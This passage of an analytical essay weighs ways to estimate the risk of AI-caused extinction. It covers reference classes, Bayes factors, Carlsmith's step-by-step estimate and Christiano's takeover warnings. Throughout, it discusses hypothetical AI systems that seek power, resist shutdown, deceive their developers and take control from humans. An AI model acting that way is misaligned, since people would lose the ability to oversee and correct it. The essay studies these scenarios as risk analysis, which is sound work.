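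A probability estimate could come from past cases. A car insurer's estimate for one driver might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is accurate enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to estimate this way. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have treated that as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit did. In their view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

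A well-tested theory could also provide a probability. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. Forecasters are left with their own judgment, which also has to draw on past cases or a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that calling a probability subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it.

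David Manheim makes a similar complaint in *Multitudinous outside views*, arguing that people should not keep using a reference class that works badly just because they can't find a better one.

These objections are a strong case against basing a law on the 10% figure, but a weaker one against having a view about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, and they accept that past catastrophes offer qualitative lessons. But they go too far in dismissing the historical comparisons, since the history of animals and empires is at least a partial test of the claim that intelligent agents tend to gather resources.

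Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay pointed out that this is a judgment about the same risk, so they should be less confident about it too if nobody can estimate that risk reliably.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky accepts base rates for some questions and tries to specify which ones. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who made detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who just gave a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Anyone predicting when the next shopper will finish should ignore the shopper's plan and say three days before Christmas, because that shopper is similar to the many already observed.

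A rough test of whether a base rate applies to a new case is whether that case differs from the old cases no more than they differ from one another. A new library passes when compared with other buildings, but humanity facing AI fails when compared with large mammals such as mammoths and giant sloths. Those animals differed in many ways, but both were wild and faced Stone Age hunters. People with governments and computers are much less like either animal than the two were like each other.

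When no reference class passes, Yudkowsky thinks people look for one that supports what they already believe, and he calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". One writer put superhuman AI in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and said such beliefs had a 0% success rate. Hanson put it with farming and industry, and Yudkowsky could put it with the origin of life. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI belonged in their class.

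For example, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in the comments on the essay about how aliens would treat us. Hanson thought the obvious guide was previous contacts between societies. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. The two reference classes come from the same history but imply opposite policies on sending signals into space.

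Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and accept vague conclusions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. Hanson doubts that this is safer. He argues that people can easily invent new concepts and theories but can test them only on familiar matters, so for unfamiliar questions they should rely on concepts that many researchers have already found useful. He has a point, because "self-improving intelligence" is also a category, and it has much less of a track record than "economic growth".

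Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging. He replies that some reference classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of their rates can still suggest a reasonable range of probabilities, and that people can at least see which classes a high or low estimate must rely on.

The spread of rates is the least convincing of these, because it depends on which classes someone chose to include. Adding five more kinds of cosmic disaster to the list would make extinction look rarer without providing any evidence about AI. Seeing what an estimate relies on is much more useful, because we can then ask the forecaster to justify that choice. A forecaster who gets 60% from history must be relying on the large mammals, and one who gets 0.001% must think they are almost irrelevant.

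Freitas-Groff also says that reference classes should start a discussion rather than end it. Yudkowsky objected mainly to people using them to end discussion, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

### Can anyone avoid choosing a class?

Hájek argues that every informative account of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, so people who distrust historical comparisons can't avoid the problem by not using them.

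On one account, a probability is just a person's degree of belief. The most permissive version requires only that beliefs be consistent, so that, for example, the chances of extinction and survival add up to 100%. This version needs no reference class, but it allows a forecaster to believe in a risk of one in a million or 99%, and nobody has a reason to take either number seriously. If a stricter version also requires beliefs to be reasonable, for example by matching known frequencies, the forecaster has to decide which frequencies to use. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise concludes that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

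Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional. AI would then have no single probability of causing extinction, only a probability given that it is a new technology, or given that it is a more capable agent. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but he concedes that it doesn't settle which condition someone who has to act should use.

The same applies to critics of base rates. Yudkowsky's causal reasoning depends on his judgment that self-improving AI is an example of something whose effects he understands. Narayanan and Kapoor can decline to give a number, but an official considering a bill still has to make a decision. If she rejects the bill because she thinks extinction is too unlikely, she has implicitly estimated its probability.

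### Combining several comparisons

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, proposes a compromise in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). Forecasters should use several reference classes, weight them by relevance, and then adjust the result for what they know about the case. Someone predicting how much she will enjoy a restaurant in a strange city might combine online reviews, a friend's advice and her general liking for Asian food. If she then eats a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, she should change her prediction. Muehlhauser also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

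His own example of an inside view beating an outside view is the speed of computer chips. Speeds had risen for decades, through several changes of technology, so the record suggested that they would keep rising. They stopped rising around 2004, for reasons of heat and energy that engineers understood.

After a reader suspected hindsight, a researcher working with Muehlhauser checked the industry's own roadmaps. The roadmaps had listed the main obstacles well in advance and were quite accurate about when these would become serious. But the researcher found nobody who had said that the obstacles *would* stop progress, only that they might. The roadmaps for 2001 to 2005 still contained speeds that turned out to be much too high, although these were officially targets, not predictions. So the engineers knew what could go wrong and roughly when, but had no good estimate of how likely it was. People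 who worry about AI because of how it works could easily be in the same position.

### How far evidence can move a prior

Freitas-Groff recommends starting from a base rate and then adjusting for arguments about AI. The standard way to adjust is to multiply the prior odds by a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, a probability of 4% means odds of 4 to 96. A Bayes factor of 10 raises the odds to 40 to 96, which gives a new probability of 40 / (40 + 96), or about 29%.

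The table applies this to Freitas-Groff's two means for extinction and to the 50% of large mammal species that died out.

| Prior | After a Bayes factor of 10 | After three independent factors of 10 | Factor needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.3% | 23% | about 3,300 |
| 4% | 29% | 98% | 24 |
| 50% | 91% | 99.9% | 1 |

Three people with different priors who see the same fairly strong evidence, and agree about how strong it is, would end up at 0.3%, 29% and 91%. They would need a lot more evidence of that strength before their priors stopped mattering. The third column also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which arguments about AI mostly aren't. The arguments that an AI would gather resources, resist being switched off and deceive its developers all depend on it having goals of its own, so all three fail if it doesn't.

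Even a Bayes factor of 10 is a lot to claim for an argument. The argument would have to be ten times as likely to seem convincing if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, and convincing arguments for disasters that never came are fairly common. Observations can be stronger evidence, but people disagree about how strong. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate imply that if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the Bayes factor would be about 10 for the sceptics but only about 1.3 for the concerned participants.

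A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. One who chooses the species comparison because AI might pursue its own goals has already used that fact to get a prior of 50%, so multiplying by ten for the same reason would be a mistake.

### How a small weight can set a floor

When a forecaster combines reference classes with an arithmetic mean, an alarming class has a large effect unless its weight is very small. If a class implies a 50% risk and has a weight of 10%, it contributes 5 percentage points, so the average is at least 5% even if every other class implies zero risk. (A geometric mean has no such floor, but it is the wrong average for rival descriptions of AI.) For the average to be as low as the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the class could have a weight of at most 0.76%, or about 1 in 130.

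By the same arithmetic, if reference classes that imply almost no risk have a combined weight of 10%, the average can't go above about 90%. A forecaster who is 99% sure of catastrophe therefore has to be almost certain that AI won't be like other inventions.

To judge whether a weight of 10% is justified, one can score each reference class as Steinhardt does in *Combining forecasts*, by how many data points it has and how closely it resembles the case. In his example, which is whether a bestselling book will stay near the top of the list, the class with the most data resembles the book least. For large mammals, the number of data points is little help because one newcomer caused nearly all the losses, so the weight has to depend mostly on resemblance.

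A weight of 10% means a 10% chance that superhuman AI will be to people roughly what people were to those animals. In an invented example, a forecaster could reach 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that AI pursues goals that conflict with people's, a 40% chance that such an AI becomes more powerful than everyone who opposes it, and a 50% chance that nobody corrects it in time. Halving all three probabilities gives a weight of 1.25% and a floor of about 0.6%.

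Being able to imagine a resemblance isn't enough to justify giving a comparison much weight. For the particle collider, a 10% weight on "things that destroy planets" would have been absurd, given the evidence from cosmic rays. Nobody has evidence of that quality about AI, so a weight far below 1% is hard to defend. But the case for 10% depends on how AI systems will behave, and we can't learn that from the history of mammoths.

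### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

If the weights depend on how AI works, a forecaster might as well estimate the risk directly from that. Joe Carlsmith does so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. He then assigns a probability to each step towards a catastrophe by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

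| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power against people's wishes and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
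| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published his estimate of about 5% in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. Unlike most of the historical extinction rates, his estimate covers disempowerment. The 5% figure also includes the chance that nobody can build the relevant AI systems by 2070, which is the first step in his calculation. Without that step, the figure would be about 8%, and someone who now regards the first two steps as settled would get about 10%.

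The result is sensitive to the inputs. Lowering each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 1.8%, and raising each by ten gives 12%. Carlsmith's own high-end inputs gave about 40%. He warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier steps coming true when they estimate the later ones, and that adding steps tends to push the answer down. The total also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. As a check, he restated the argument with fewer steps, and also in terms of what would have to go right.

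Base rates come into this estimate in several places. For the first step, Carlsmith relies partly on research at Open Philanthropy, and Freitas-Groff notes that two of its main reports on when advanced AI will arrive use reference classes of a sort. For the later steps, Carlsmith considers how people have responded to other dangerous technologies, as evidence about whether people correct their mistakes. Accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have mostly avoided cloning humans.

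He also has a doubt about the argument as a whole, because it describes a very specific way for things to go and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He tried to allow for this "hazily" in his numbers, and made a similar allowance for the fact that most of the people he discusses AI with are worried about it.

Applying history to each step separately has an advantage over choosing one reference class for the whole question. Researchers could count how often governments tighten the rules after an industrial accident, and those cases are reasonably similar to an AI accident. But no such record exists for the third step, whether dangerous systems will be much easier to build than safe ones. Carlsmith bases his 40% for this step on how developers train AI, and he says he finds the question hard to think about. If the figure were 4%, his total estimate would be 0.5%.

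### Christiano's warning

The most alarming recent estimate from a leading researcher also comes from reasoning about how AI works. Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures with a warning about the next three years, just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and someone trying to stop them would be about as effective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

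In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview a few days later, Christiano said that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports nearly 50% over three years if the companies take no proactive steps. A constant 10% a year would give only 27% over three years, so the two figures are consistent only if the annual risk rises over time or the lack of precautions greatly increases it.

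Christiano argues that AI may soon speed up its own development so much that its makers lose control of it partway through. They would find it hard to stop because a rival could steal the system while they waited. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and the risk of a takeover at full speed is well above 10%, the chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists must be well above 30%.

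Nothing in the historical record rules this out. A 30% risk would be extraordinarily high for a new invention, but among peoples and animals that met a more capable newcomer, rates of disempowerment ranged from 11.5% to nearly 100%. History is less helpful for assessing the one-in-three figure, which is mostly a judgment about how fast AI research will go.

The next year probably won't settle much, either. A year without a takeover is 90% likely according to Christiano and 99.9% likely according to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, so the Bayes factor in the sceptic's favour would be only 1.1. Three years without a takeover would be better evidence against a forecast of 50% for that period, with a factor of about two, but only if the companies had taken no extra precautions in the meantime.

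### Keeping a range

Someone who can't choose between these estimates could report a range. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) point out that people use probabilities for different purposes. A cost-benefit analysis of a policy requires a fairly exact number. Deciding which of two dangers deserves more attention requires only a ranking, and getting different groups to cooperate may require only an upper or lower limit that they all accept.

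As an example of a range, Rowe and Beard use an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. They argue that a risk that could be as high as 7% a year deserves much more attention than one known to be small. Officials might instead conclude from such a range that nobody knows anything about the risk and that they can ignore it.

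A wide range can still mislead because, as Rowe and Beard note, policymakers and journalists tend to reduce it to its midpoint or one end. Single numbers cause confusion too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which is far above most estimates from history. An upper limit can also be high simply because nobody has worked to lower it, so an inventive pessimist could make almost anything look urgent. A limit that stays high after years of research is a better reason to worry.

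Many decisions can be made without narrowing the range. Suppose the risk of extinction is between 0.03% and 4%, and some measure would cut it by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, that would save an average of 240,000 lives at the low end and 32 million at the high end. At $10 million per life, roughly the value that US regulators use, the measure would be worth $2.4 trillion or $320 trillion. A $50 billion programme of safety testing that achieved this would be worthwhile at either end. But a delay in AI development that achieved the same reduction and cost the world $20 trillion would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 0.25%, so that decision would depend on where in the range the risk lies.

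Christiano's proposal is closer to the expensive kind. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants the companies to stop work on better algorithms right now, and he explains in the interview that the pause should last until they can protect their systems and research from theft. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Better security at AI companies would probably pass both tests, since stolen models could do harm without any takeover, but a long pause would fail the first unless it had large benefits of another kind.

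The assumption that a measure cuts the risk by a tenth may be the weakest part of any such calculation. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it is clear what would happen if people did nothing about asteroids. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable to sell them. A forecaster who says 4% has usually assumed some amount of safety work, and an official who doesn't know how much can't tell what a new law would add.
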